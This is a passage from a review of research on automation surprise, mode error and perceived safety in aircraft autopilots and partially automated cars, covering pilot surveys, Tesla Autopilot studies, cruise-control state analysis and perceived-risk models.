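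The team wrote both the mental model and the system as state machines, which list every state a machine can be in and what moves it from one to another. A computer program then searched all possible sequences of inputs for points where the two differed. It found this surprise in a fraction of a second. When the team changed the design to remove it, the program found another surprise, then a third after a further change. The autopilot could therefore surprise a pilot without malfunctioning, and an apparently sensible repair could create a new problem. However, the researchers reconstructed the mental model themselves and did not establish what this captain believed.

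### Missing actions and unexpected actions

Oliver Carsten and Marieke Martens applied the idea to cars in *How can humans understand their automated cars?* (2018). They distinguished surprises in which the automation fails to do something the user expects from those in which it does something the user does not expect. The aircraft that failed to level off is an example of the first kind. A car that brakes on an empty road is an example of the second, and some Tesla owners have complained that their cars do this.

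People can easily overlook a missing action because nothing happens to attract their attention. A passenger who is reading will still feel hard braking, but only someone who is watching the road and expects the car to slow will notice that it has failed to brake. Missing actions are therefore particularly dangerous for supervisors, who have to detect them and act, while unexpected actions are the more obvious nuisance for passengers.

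Carsten and Martens proposed four qualities that a car's interface should have to reduce surprises:

- Observability is whether users can detect and understand the system's status.
- Predictability is whether its actions are observable, understandable and reliable enough for users to plan their own.
- Timeliness is whether information comes early enough for users to understand it and respond.
- Directability is whether user and system can influence each other to achieve the best joint performance.

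Their notion of predictability includes understanding and reliability, as well as the ability to tell in advance what a car will do. The qualities overlap, since an action must be observable to be predictable in their sense, but they still help identify what went wrong in a particular case. In the simulator, the small abbreviations made the autopilot's status hard to observe, and the change came too late for the captain to take it into account. The captain could direct the autopilot easily enough, since one turn of the wheel changed the climb, but that turn also did something the captain had not intended.

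Carsten and Martens also allow for positive surprises, in which the system handles a situation well. Suppose a driver thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the car will get past a badly parked van without help, and it does so smoothly. This is as surprising as a sudden stop that the driver thought equally unlikely, but much more welcome. But even a pleasant surprise shows that the driver's mental model was wrong. If the driver concludes that the car can pass any parked vehicle, the next surprise may be a failure.

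### Two explanations of surprise

Researchers disagree about why people fail to anticipate what automation does. One explanation, of which Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published an influential version in 2010, treats surprise as a lapse by the user. When automation works reliably, people come to trust it too much and check it less. Each uneventful hour seems to confirm that checking is unnecessary, so they become more careless until something goes wrong and they lack the information to understand it. This explanation assumes that an observer can judge the user against a proper amount of attention for the task. Parasuraman and Manzey recognise that the situation and the design of the automation also matter, but they want to make users more resistant to complacency.

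The other explanation is that surprise is a normal step in making sense of a complex system. Rankin, Woltjer and Field (2016), in *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit*, argue that people interpret what they see through a "frame", a working account of how events are connected. The frame sets their expectations, which direct their attention. They are surprised when an observation does not fit the frame. They may then dismiss the observation, extend the frame to include it, compare other frames or switch to a new one. If no frame fits, they may stop trying to explain the problem and do something they know will keep them in control.

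Rankin and colleagues interviewed 20 pilots, who had an average of 10,892 flying hours, and collected 48 cases of surprise. In one case, during the descent, the crew received a warning that their airspeed sensors disagreed, but all the speed indicators showed the same value. After another warning, the engines unexpectedly increased power and the aircraft began to climb. After three or four minutes of confusion, the captain switched off the automation and flew by hand. The crew had looked hard for an explanation, so inattention does not account for their confusion.

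Another case is harder to assign to one explanation. While the captain was out of the cockpit, a first officer saw a fuel imbalance warning and found a difference of 600 kg between the two wing tanks. The first officer decided that there was a leak, and the captain agreed after returning to the cockpit. They followed the leak checklist and shut down a healthy engine, but the real fault was a damaged valve. Neither pilot noticed that one tank still held as much fuel as before take-off. A supporter of the first explanation could say that the pilots failed to check an important reading. Rankin and colleagues would reply that the pilots' belief in a leak determined which readings they thought important.

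The two explanations suggest different remedies. If surprises come from carelessness, airlines should train pilots to monitor the automation better. If they come from the complexity of the system, airlines and manufacturers should simplify it, improve its feedback and prepare pilots for unforeseen situations. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, supports the second view with an accident. The crew had no appropriate training, written guidance or documentation, and little chance of having learned about the problem from experience, so more vigilance would not have given them the knowledge they lacked.

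Researchers have had some success training pilots for the unforeseen. Mohrmann and Field (2026), in *Training sensemaking for the modern flight deck*, found that their training increased behaviour related to managing contingencies. Several kinds of behaviour were also associated with better performance, but these associations were no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

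### A survey of 200 airline pilots

In *Models of Automation Surprise*, de Boer and Dekker (2017) tested the two explanations against a survey of 200 pilots in the Netherlands. When asked to recall the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", 180 of the pilots described an event. The survey suggests that surprises are common but mostly harmless. In *Automation surprise*, an analysis of the same data, de Boer and Hurts report that pilots experienced about three a year. At a median of 28 flights a month, this is roughly one in every 110 flights. In 90 per cent of cases the aircraft did not enter an undesired state, and only one event caused damage.

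De Boer and Dekker identified three points on which the explanations predict different answers:

| Question | If surprise is a lapse | If surprise is part of sensemaking | What pilots answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did you trust the automation less afterwards? | Considerably less | Not necessarily | 59% reported no change, and 9% chose 4 or more on a scale from 1 (no change) to 6 (much less trust) |
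| Who or what discovered the surprise? | An alarm or a colleague | The pilot | 89% the pilot, 7% an alerting system, 5% a colleague |
| What caused it? | Too much trust, or loss of awareness | Lack of knowledge about the automation | 63% named a system malfunction, among other causes |

De Boer and Dekker conclude that the sensemaking explanation fits all three answers. The result on trust is the most persuasive. If the first explanation were right, a single surprise should seriously damage trust, but few pilots reported a large drop. Still, 41 per cent did lose some trust, and people can misremember how they felt before an event.

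The answers about discovery are less informative than they look. Pilots taking the survey had to recall a time they had exclaimed in surprise, which favours events they noticed themselves. A pilot who missed a problem until an alarm sounded might remember it as a warning and not as a moment of wondering what the automation was doing. De Boer and Dekker also acknowledge that pilots may prefer to remember solving the problem themselves.

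The answers about causes give the weakest support. Pilots could choose several causes, and they gave 315 for the 180 events. De Boer and Dekker interpret "system malfunction" as a sign that pilots misunderstood the system, because aircraft systems are so reliable that a real fault is unlikely. This is plausible, and the climb in the simulator shows how a pilot can blame a working system. But the pilots did not say that they had misunderstood anything, and the survey included no check of which systems had failed.

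Pilots named too much trust or complacency 38 times, which De Boer and Dekker report as 12 per cent. That is a share of the 315 causes, whereas the 63 per cent for malfunctions is a share of the 180 events. As a share of events, too much trust comes to 21 per cent. Lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems received 19 per cent. If this is also a share of events, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, the opposite of what the sensemaking explanation predicts. When the survey asked about surprises in general, pilots instead rated lack of knowledge higher, at an average of 3.1 out of 6, compared with 2.9 for too much trust.

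De Boer and Dekker also report that the answers about trust and discovery were statistically significant. Their tests show only that pilots did not spread their answers evenly over the available options, and neither explanation predicts an even spread. The survey makes it doubtful that most surprises come from complacency alone, but it does not rule out complacency as a contributing cause. Both explanations can also apply to the same event, since a person may check a system too seldom and misunderstand what they see when they do.

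### Surprise in a car that drives correctly

Most research on surprise in automated driving has dealt with emergencies or with handing control back to the driver. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Encountering Automation Surprise in Everyday Automated Driving* whether surprise also happens on ordinary trips when the car drives correctly. Martens, who had helped to set out the four interface qualities, co-wrote the paper.

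The team drove 20 people, 16 men and 4 women, along a 17 km route near Eindhoven in the Netherlands. The route was mostly motorway, with roundabouts but no traffic lights or pedestrian crossings. Each participant sat in the back of a Renault Espace, behind a partition that hid a human driver. A screen on the partition showed live video of the road and the dashboard, and a dummy steering wheel in front of the participant turned with the real one. The team asked participants to imagine the car was highly automated and gave them a video of funny animals to watch.

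Each person rode the route twice. On only one ride, a wristband vibrated for a second before certain events, such as a lane change or a roundabout. The team varied which ride came first. Participants knew that the wristband would vibrate before some events but not which ones, and they did not have to respond. The driver also made planned manoeuvres, including overtaking and slowing suddenly near a speed camera. Afterwards, the researchers interviewed the participants and analysed video of where they had looked.

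Participants described both kinds of surprise that Carsten and Martens identify. One did not understand why the car had braked harshly, "because I didn't see any car in front". Another felt a little unsafe when the car slowed suddenly on a clear road. A third expected the car to overtake a slow vehicle, but it stayed behind. None of these events was an emergency or a malfunction.

These surprises often occurred when people were paying attention to the driving. They watched the road and formed an opinion of what the car should do, so they could be surprised when it did something else. Participants absorbed in the video sometimes missed lane changes. One said that they had not really looked up, so they "didn't really have to predict anything". This fits the sensemaking explanation better than the idea that surprise comes from too little attention, at least when the car fails to do something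 people expect. A passenger who is not watching can still be startled by hard braking.

People varied widely in how much they looked up. The team counted a look away from the video as a glance if it lasted less than three seconds, and as looking around if it lasted longer. Looking around took up between 0.4 and 66 per cent of a ride, and the number of glances ranged from 4 to 88. Each person behaved fairly consistently from one ride to the next, with a correlation of 0.84 for looking around and 0.55 for glances. A designer therefore cannot assume either that a typical passenger will see the reason for a manoeuvre or that they will miss it.

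The wristband did not suit everyone either. One participant felt more distracted with it but also more confident. Another mostly watched the road because they did not know when the next warning would come. A third disliked "the constant report from the car". These comments suggest that advance notice can reassure some passengers and make others more watchful. However, the study did not test whether the vibrations reduced surprise. The team analysed the two rides together and treated the wristband as a way to prompt reflection.

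The study also cannot show how often surprises happen. The interviewers asked about moments participants found surprising or hard to interpret, but did not define automation surprise or ask people to identify instances of it. This let participants use their own words. Dong and colleagues decided afterwards which remarks and reactions counted as automation surprise, and other researchers might classify them differently. For instance, feeling curious and checking the road could be a reaction to a surprise or just a break from the video.

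The setting may have made the car harder to understand. Participants saw the road ahead through a camera, and some tried to check mirrors or indicators that were missing or did not work. Nineteen of the 20 participants were aged 23 to 33. Four people drove the car, and the team did not require them to drive in exactly the same way. As in other Wizard-of-Oz studies, "correct" driving here means competent human driving, so the results do not show how passengers react to the particular ways automated cars drive.

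### Surprise and the unpredictable but effective car

Automation surprise explains how a user can find a capable car unpredictable even when neither is at fault. The car responds to something the user has not noticed, or follows a rule the user does not know, and gives the user too little notice to adjust their expectations. This happened to the Dutch passengers on ordinary roads, and to the AstaZero participant who wanted to know earlier how the car would pass the cyclist.

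The survey of pilots also suggests that a surprise need not lower a person's overall opinion of a system, since most pilots trusted the automation as much after the event as before. However, trust is not the same as perceived effectiveness, and pilots have training and long experience that car passengers lack.

But a car can be unpredictable without causing surprise. Someone who thinks the car is equally likely to overtake or stay behind cannot predict what it will do, yet neither action will surprise them. The concept of automation surprise covers failed expectations better than it covers the uncertainty of having no clear expectation.

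Automation surprise does not explain why people judge the car effective, although a surprise can lower that judgement. Dong and colleagues did not ask participants to rate the car's effectiveness, so their study does not show whether surprised passengers still thought it drove well.

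## Mode error

Some automation surprises begin with the user's own action. In the simulated climb past 5,000 feet, the captain turned a wheel, which cancelled the levelling-off only because the autopilot had just changed modes.

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or situation. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a remote control that works several devices. Someone watching a film on a video recorder presses "mute" when the telephone rings, and nothing happens. The remote is still in its recorder mode, and "mute" works only in its television mode. The buttons look the same in both modes, so the viewer has to remember which device they selected last.

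A mode error is an action, or a failure to act, that would suit one mode but not the mode the system is in. The cognitive scientist Donald Norman traced such errors to devices that let people do something "one way in one mode and another way in another mode" (quoted in Sarter and Woods, 1993, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*). *A systematic review of mode awareness measurements for automated driving* distinguishes mode error from mode confusion, in which the user believes the system is in a different mode from the actual one. A driver can therefore be confused for several minutes without making a mode error.

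Early research on mode error dealt mainly with simple devices, such as word processors, that responded only to the user's actions. An autopilot can also change mode by itself, for instance when the aircraft reaches a chosen height or is about to fly dangerously slowly. Sarter and Woods therefore argued in a 1995 essay that supervisors need mode awareness, the ability to track and anticipate what an automated system does. A supervisor who lacks it can make a mode error by doing nothing when the system has changed mode and requires intervention.

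### A study of 20 airline pilots

Sarter and Woods tested mode awareness in 20 airline pilots who used a flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. Fourteen were experienced on the Boeing 737-300, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers built the trip around problems that pilots had reported in an earlier survey. During quiet periods, they asked questions such as what the pilot expected the displays to show next.

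Fewer than six pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but more than 14 had trouble with each of seven other tasks, including abandoning a take-off. The researchers asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttle on. Below 64 knots, the automatic throttle pushes the levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back, so the pilot has to disconnect it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Their answer would have worked above 64 knots, where the system switches to another mode and the pilot can position the levers by hand. Of the four who answered correctly, one was following what seemed to be standard procedure and did not know the reason for it.

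Three of the 20 pilots could explain the modes of the automatic throttle after the flight but had not applied that knowledge to the aborted take-off. Others discovered gaps in their knowledge, and one said, "I never knew that I did not know this."

Some pilots also entered a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would use it. Five of the six trainees made this mistake, nine times in all, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots, who made it once each. Experience seems to have helped with this, but five of the experienced pilots still tried to start an automatic approach without first selecting a lower altitude, and were surprised that the aircraft did not descend.

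The results do not show how often pilots make mode errors on ordinary flights, because the researchers chose situations likely to expose such errors. For the aborted take-off, pilots only described what they would do. In a real one, some of those who forgot the automatic throttle might have felt the levers moving and held them back.

### How mode error differs from automation surprise

A mode error is something a driver does or fails to do. It can happen without an automation surprise, which is something the driver discovers, and the surprise can happen without the error. Two incidents on English roads show this. For *Is partially automated driving, a bad idea?*, Banks, Eriksson and colleagues filmed people driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a Level 2 system.

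One driver wanted to find out whether Autopilot would take an exit by itself. The driver signalled and held both hands just off the steering wheel, but had already turned it slightly, which switched Autopilot off. For a short time nobody was steering. When the car did not take the exit, the driver took hold of the wheel and said, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it." This was a mode error, because the driver acted as if Autopilot were still steering. The driver never discovered the error, and so may have been mildly surprised that the car missed the exit, but not that Autopilot was off.

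Another driver was surprised by a collision warning but had not mistaken the mode. The driver had both hands on the wheel and knew that Autopilot was on when the Tesla sounded the warning for a car stopped ahead in a right-turn lane, which an ordinary driver would not consider a hazard. The driver took over and did not use Autopilot again during the trip.

When a mode error leads to a surprise, the time between the two can be critical. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner's approach to Bangalore in 1990, during which the pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected altitude, the new selection also activated a mode that idled the engines and ignored the programmed height limits. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know the aircraft was so close to the earlier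 altitude and therefore had no reason to expect a mode change.

### A cruise control with five states

Asaf Degani had a less serious surprise in a car with ordinary cruise control, which keeps a set speed but does not steer. In slow traffic on a rainy night, he set it to 40 mph. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at about 60 mph for some ten miles, and forgot about the cruise control. At his exit he lifted his foot, expecting the car to slow down for a bend at the end of the ramp. When its speed fell just below 40 mph, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control as the car sped into an empty junction.

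Andre and Degani describe the system as five combinations of what the machine and the driver are doing. The table also shows what happens in each combination if the driver lifts off the accelerator or presses "resume". Where there is a stored speed, it is 40 mph.

| State | How the car gets there | Driver lifts off the accelerator at 60 mph | Driver presses "resume" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Off | Driver switches the system off | Car keeps slowing | No effect |
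| 2. On, no speed stored | Driver switches it on | Car keeps slowing | No effect |
| 3. On, speed stored, but not engaged | Driver brakes in state 4 or 5 | Car keeps slowing | Car goes to 40 mph and holds it (state 5) |
| 4. Engaged, but driver is going faster | Driver presses the accelerator in state 5 | Car slows to 40 mph and holds it (state 5) | Already engaged |
| 5. Active | Driver sets a speed, presses "resume", or lets the speed fall to 40 mph in state 4 | Does not apply, since the car is holding 40 mph | Already engaged |

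Lifting off the accelerator therefore leads to different speeds in states 2 and 4. Suppose that without cruise control the car would have slowed to 25 mph by the bend. In state 4 it arrives at 40 mph. The sideways force in a bend grows with the square of the speed, so the tyres need about 2.6 times as much grip. The "resume" button has a similar problem. In state 3 it makes a car travelling at 25 mph speed up and a car travelling at 60 mph slow down, while in state 2 it does nothing.

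The change from state 4 to state 5 is the only one the driver does not make directly with a button or pedal. In Degani's car, nothing on the dashboard distinguished state 4 from state 2. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have told from the controls what would happen next. If that driver thought the two states equally likely, either outcome would carry one bit of surprisal. Degani had forgotten the system, so the jolt was far more surprising to him.

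The analysis assumes that drivers do not remember what they did earlier. This is strict, since most people remember switching on cruise control a minute earlier. It is more realistic after ten miles, or for someone who takes the wheel from another driver.

### Mode confusion on the road

The Tesla drivers had more to keep track of than Degani, because Autopilot also steered. Banks and colleagues observed 12 people aged 20 to 49 as each drove for about 40 minutes on public roads and motorways in Warwickshire, with a safety driver beside them. All had used lane-keeping assistance and adaptive cruise control, which also keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead.

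Four of the 12 drivers were confused about the mode, five times in all. Each time, they thought Autopilot was on when it was off. Some had turned the wheel without realizing that this switched Autopilot off, some had not engaged it properly, and some had misread the display. One driver pulled the lever to engage Autopilot and let go of the wheel, although the display still showed manual driving. The driver then looked at the display and quickly took the wheel again.

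Five cases in about eight hours of driving is a high rate, but it probably does not apply to ordinary trips. The videos came from an experiment on how people hand over and take back control, and the researchers prompted drivers to do both. The extra switching gave drivers more chances to lose track of which mode the car was in. The car also ran an early version of Autopilot, and nobody drove it long enough to learn how it behaved.

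An earlier study suggested that such learning would largely solve the problem. Banks and Stanton (2015), in *Discovering driver-vehicle coordination problems in future automated control systems*, asked two drivers to think aloud while using a prototype that combined steering and speed control on a 16-mile stretch of main road. One was new to the system and thought it was on when it was off. Unsure of its state, the driver decided to press the brake and "start all over again". The other had used it for several hours the week before and knew it well, but was alarmed and asked, "What happened there?" when it did something unexpected.

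Banks and Stanton conclude that new users are more prone to mode error and experienced users to automation surprise. They argue that mode error is less relevant to driving because drivers quickly learn a car's states. The study had only one driver of each kind, so its results can suggest this difference but not establish it. The new driver also responded sensibly by braking, which put the system into a known state. Any mode error therefore lay in what the driver had done before realizing they were unsure of the system's state.

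Newer cars can also have more modes to learn. In *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025), 16 people drove a Volvo XC90 in manual, Level 2 and Level 3 modes on a public highway near Gothenburg. A hidden driver in the back simulated Level 3. Some participants accidentally switched off Level 2, and some did not know which mode they were in after leaving Level 3. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which drivers made more mode errors when they alternated between Level 2 and Level 3 than when they had only Level 2.

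### What drivers think each action does

Drivers can lose track of the car's mode because they do not know which actions change it. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, asked 838 licensed drivers, mostly in the United States and Britain, to imagine braking, steering or accelerating while the car drove itself. For each action, respondents said whether the driver or the car would then mainly control the speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead and the steering. The table shows the percentage who chose the driver.

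| Driver's action | Level 2: speed | Level 2: distance | Level 2: steering | Level 3: speed | Level 3: distance | Level 3: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presses the brake | 87.4 | 84.8 | 76.9 | 82.8 | 74.1 | 51.9 |
| Turns the wheel | 46.1 | 47.1 | 93.9 | 43.4 | 43.4 | 85.4 |
| Presses the accelerator | 86.4 | 73.0 | 44.4 | 82.3 | 67.3 | 40.8 |

Most people expected to take over the control they had just used, but they disagreed about the rest. After turning the wheel, nearly half thought they would also control the speed and distance. The Delft team checked the manuals for nine models with Level 2 features, each from a different brand, and in all nine the car keeps control of both. A driver who turns the wheel and thinks the car is now fully manual could be startled when it accelerates.

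The opposite mistake is less common but more dangerous. All nine models stop controlling speed and distance when the driver brakes, but about 15 per cent of respondents thought the car would still keep its distance at Level 2. A driver who believes this may brake lightly, then lift their foot and wait for the car to respond to the traffic ahead.

Turning the wheel switches off steering support in five of the nine models but not in the other four, so no answer about steering would be right for every car, and a driver who has learned one car correctly can make a mode error in another. However, the survey respondents were describing what they expected of an imaginary car with no display, and only 229 of them had used both adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance. Many of the others were guessing, although fewer than 3 per cent of answers were "I don't know".

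Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) asked people similar questions about their own cars in *Design intent gets lost in translation*. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, surveyed 1,260 owners for the study, all of whom used Level 2 systems from Tesla, General Motors, Ford or Nissan. The owners watched a video of a driver steering from one side of the lane to the other and said how their own system would respond. At the time, the Ford and Nissan systems kept steering along with the driver, while the Tesla and General Motors systems stopped steering.

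Most owners of all four makes thought their system stayed on, so most Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong, although they had owned their cars for 21 and 14 months on average. A Tesla owner who moves over to give a lorry more room may switch off the steering support and then relax, believing it is still on. The driver who tried to take the exit made the same error.

Many owners also misunderstood when they could let go of the wheel. The General Motors and Ford systems allow hands-free driving on certain roads, but 59 per cent of General Motors owners and 46 per cent of Ford owners thought their system was not designed for long periods of hands-free driving. The Tesla and Nissan systems require hands on the wheel, but 45 per cent of Tesla owners and 38 per cent of Nissan owners thought they could let go for 30 seconds or more.

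These owners may have understood their cars better than most. To take part, they had to find three pieces of information on a picture of their dashboard display, and 1,491 people failed this test. But the owners answered from memory, without using their system. In a real car, some might have noticed that the steering support had switched off.

### Whether behaviour reveals mode awareness

Researchers often infer mode awareness from behaviour, such as whether drivers watch the road or how quickly they take over. Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that this is unreliable. In their example, a driver who answers a text message while using a Level 2 system may be confused about the mode, believing that the car is in Level 3, or may know that it is in Level 2 and be misusing it. A confused driver can also behave correctly by chance or because the car's display prompts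 them to.

Behaviour can be a misleading measure of mode confusion. Suppose 100 people are using Level 2, and 10 of them think it is Level 3. Eight of those 10 text, and so do 18 of the 90 who know the correct mode. Only eight of the 26 people texting, or 31 per cent, are confused. A researcher who counted everyone texting as confused would report 26 cases instead of 10, and would still miss the two confused people who did not text.

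Texting at Level 2 is dangerous whatever the driver believes, which is a good reason to measure behaviour in a safety test. A designer deciding what to change also needs to know what drivers believe, because a clearer display may help the eight confused drivers and do little for the 18 who already know the mode.

Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures. One method, by Kurpiers and colleagues, tests drivers' knowledge of each mode with a questionnaire and records their gaze and driving. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Dutch research organisation TNO, notes that such combinations reduce dependence on any one measure but take a lot of time. Drivers can misunderstand the questions in a questionnaire, slow reactions can come from tiredness, and interrupting drivers with a task may change how they behave.

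Drivers' comments can reveal some confusion that an observer would miss. Banks and Stanton thought that their two drivers' problems would have gone unnoticed without the spoken commentary, because the driving looked smooth from the outside. In the Tesla study, the researchers counted a mode confusion when a driver said the system was in one mode and it was in another. A driver's statement is better evidence of what they believe than a hand off the wheel, but this method misses confused drivers who say nothing.

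Drivers with similar beliefs about a system can also differ in how they expect to behave when using it. Ford and Nissan owners stated much the same beliefs about steering support as other owners, but when they imagined passing a pickup truck that was swerving in the next lane, they were 48 per cent less likely to say that they would have no hands on the wheel. A questionnaire about modes would not have detected this difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest that a system that steers together with its driver influences people without their recognising how it works. The survey did not assign cars at random, however, so the difference might also come from the kinds of people who buy each make.

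Counts of mode confusion also depend on how each study defines it, which makes them hard to compare. The Gothenburg researchers included uncertainty about the driver's role, as well as cases in which drivers know the mode but do not adjust their behaviour to it. A driver who knows that Level 3 is on but still holds the wheel out of habit would fit their definition but not a narrower one.

### Passengers and hidden modes

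Robotaxi passengers cannot make most of these errors, because they do not steer, brake or supervise, but a few remain possible. For example, if the car stops in a queue just short of the destination, a passenger might think the trip has finished and open the door into a cycle lane. A "pull over" button could cause a similar error if it made the car stop at once on a side street but continue to the next exit on a motorway.

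More often, a passenger would be unable to tell which mode the car is in. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) defines a mode as an operational state with a given set of behaviours, goals and priorities. By this definition, a car can have modes that nobody selects and no display shows. For example, a robotaxi might normally join a main road when it has a gap of at least five seconds, but require eight seconds for a while after its microphones pick up a siren. A passenger who knows both rules and can judge a six-second gap exactly still cannot predict whether the car will go, unless they also heard the siren. If the gap is shorter than five seconds or longer than eight, the car does the same thing in either mode.

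A car can be hard to predict even without such modes. It may always follow one rule but surprise a passenger who cannot see what the rule depends on, as at the roundabouts, where the passenger could not see the gaps. The AstaZero participants had no controls and no modes to confuse, so mode error cannot explain why they found the aggressive car unpredictable.

Mode errors could occur if a manufacturer offered the two AstaZero styles as settings. Suppose the car approaches a red light and the supervisor thinks it is in its gentle setting, but someone else has chosen the sporty one. The supervisor might mistake the late braking for a fault and intervene unnecessarily. The opposite confusion would be worse, because a supervisor who wrongly believed the car was in its sporty setting might keep waiting for it to brake when it had failed to detect the light.

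## Predictability and safety, felt and measured

People can feel more or less safe than they are, so whether predictability makes them feel safer is a separate question from whether it makes a crash less likely.

### Whether predictable cars feel safer

From 2019 to 2024, the European Union funded SHAPE-IT, a research project on how people interact with automated vehicles. The project's report *Perceived safety and predictability of human/AV interactions* (Figalova, He and colleagues, 2023) calls predictability a key factor in how safe passengers feel. But it cites earlier work for this claim, and its own experiments relate to the claim only indirectly.

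In the most relevant of these experiments, people in a driving simulator supervised a Level 2 car while other vehicles merged in front of it and braked. The experiment compared five interfaces that gave drivers different information, by sight or sound. Sounds that conveyed what the car was doing helped drivers understand the automation and feel safer. Xiaolin He (2024), in *Driver's perceived risk in relation to automated vehicle behaviour*, adds that interfaces combining sight and sound increased perceived safety the most, but an interface alone could help only to a limited extent in highly critical events.

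This result suggests that information about manoeuvres can make people feel safer, but not necessarily because it helps them predict what the car will do. A car that announces it is braking for a merging lorry also shows that it has detected the lorry, and that may be what reassures the driver.

Another SHAPE-IT experiment measured how people drove. Participants in a simulated Level 3 car worked on another task and had to take over ten times in about 40 minutes. For one group, a strip of lights around the windscreen showed how reliable the automation currently was, in four colours from green to red. In the second half of the experiment, drivers without the lights sped up and slowed down more jerkily than before, while those with the lights did not. Figalova and colleagues interpret this difference as better control of the car among drivers with the lights. Smoothness is only an indirect sign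 of safety, because a smooth driver can still crash.

### A formula for perceived risk

He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, treat the feeling of risk as a judgement of how hard it would be to avoid a collision. Their main formula is

R(t) = A(pₛ, pₙ, vₛ′, vₙ′) × W(vₛ)

Here R(t) is the perceived risk at time t, s stands for the user's own car and n for a neighbouring vehicle. Each vehicle has a position p and an actual velocity v, and v′ is its velocity as the user perceives it. A is the avoidance difficulty: the smallest change in the user's own velocity, by braking, steering or both, that would take the car off a collision course. W is a weight that increases with the car's speed, because faster crashes are worse:

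W = (speed ÷ reference speed)^α

The reference speed can be the speed limit, and the researchers choose α to fit people's ratings.

Predictability enters the model through the perceived velocity, which has three parts:

v′ = v + aτ + u

The term aτ accounts for a vehicle speeding up or slowing down, where a is its acceleration and τ is a short time. The last term, u, is an imagined velocity towards the other vehicle that represents what the user fears might happen, such as a sudden stop by the car ahead or an imprecise movement by their own car. It is larger when the user is less certain about how a vehicle will move.

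In this example, one car follows another in the same lane, and both are 1.8 metres wide. The table shows the avoidance difficulty, A, in metres per second. In the middle column, the rear car is closing on the front car at 30 km/h. In the last column, both cars are travelling at the same speed, but the user imagines them closing at 3 metres per second.

| Gap between the cars | Really closing at 30 km/h | Same speed, imagined closing at 3 m/s |
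|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| 20 m | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 10 m | 1.48 | 0.53 |

The values are small because a slight sideways movement is enough to miss the other car. If the user had no doubts about either car, every value in the last column would be zero. In this model, uncertainty can therefore make a steady, uneventful drive feel risky, especially when the cars are close together.

The team tested the model on two sets of ratings. In the first, people in a simulator had supervised a Level 2 car through 18 encounters with merging and braking vehicles and rated the risk of each from 0 to 10. The model explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the average ratings, but only 58 per cent when the team removed the uncertainty about motion from it. In the second, people had driven a simulated car themselves and met obstacles that appeared suddenly. Removing the uncertainty there lowered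 the figure from 90 to 81 per cent.

These results are weaker evidence about unpredictable automated cars than they seem. In the merging encounters, most of the uncertainty concerned the other vehicle. The spread of imagined forward velocities that best fitted the ratings was 4.28 metres per second for the other vehicle and 0.80 for the participant's own car. In the obstacle data, the uncertainty did concern the participant's own car, but no automation was driving it.

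A simpler model with no uncertainty term also explained 90 per cent of the variation in the merging data, using only the distance to the vehicle ahead and how hard that vehicle braked. In an earlier version, halving the smallest gap added 1.7 points to the rating, and braking at 8 instead of 2 metres per second squared added 1.2. He's model fits these ratings only with the uncertainty term, but that does not show that people's feelings depend on it.

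A single rating also doesn't show how a feeling changes over time. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, showed 2,164 people short video clips of 105 motorway encounters. The team used participants' 141,628 ratings of the most dangerous moment in each clip to reconstruct how perceived risk rose and fell. Two clips with the same peak could differ in how long the feeling lasted. A passenger who waits ten seconds to learn whether the car will stop might therefore give the same rating as one who has a brief fright.

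The reconstructed risk usually faded more slowly than it rose, partly because the team assumed curves of that general shape, based on continuous ratings from a separate simulator study.

### Smoother driving

In the Delft simulator study in which every automated trial included a silent failure near a motorcyclist, George and colleagues found that participants tended to feel less safe in trials with more jerk, which is how abruptly acceleration changes (slope −0.22, p = 0.01). The team had not predicted this and presents it as something to test in future experiments. They examined seven ratings and nine measures of driving, which makes 63 possible links, and did not correct for the number of tests. About three links would be expected to pass the 5 per cent threshold by chance.

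The simulator did not move, so the 24 participants could not feel the jerk. They also did some of the steering, so people who felt unsafe may have steered more abruptly and caused the jerk themselves. Even if smooth motion does make people feel safer, it need not be predictable, because a car can change lanes smoothly when nobody expects it to.

In the same analysis, participants appeared to feel safer in trials where the car spent longer in the lane for oncoming traffic (slope 0.22, p = 0.04). This result is just as tentative, but it may reflect a concern about the car returning to its own lane too early. One participant complained that it had done so, which could have caused a crash with the vehicle it was passing.

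### Tesla drivers who disagreed with their cars

In October 2020, Tesla began offering its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta, a Level 2 system that extended Autopilot from highways to other roads. In *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024) analysed interviews with 99 FSD Beta users. They searched the transcripts for passages that mentioned both a driving task and a feeling of safety or trust, then judged whether the car had followed the driver's reasons, for example by braking as early for a stop sign as the driver wanted.

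| Task | Felt safe, reasons followed | Felt safe, reasons not followed | Felt unsafe, reasons followed | Felt unsafe, reasons not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 19 | 7 | 0 | 21 |
| Lane changing | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
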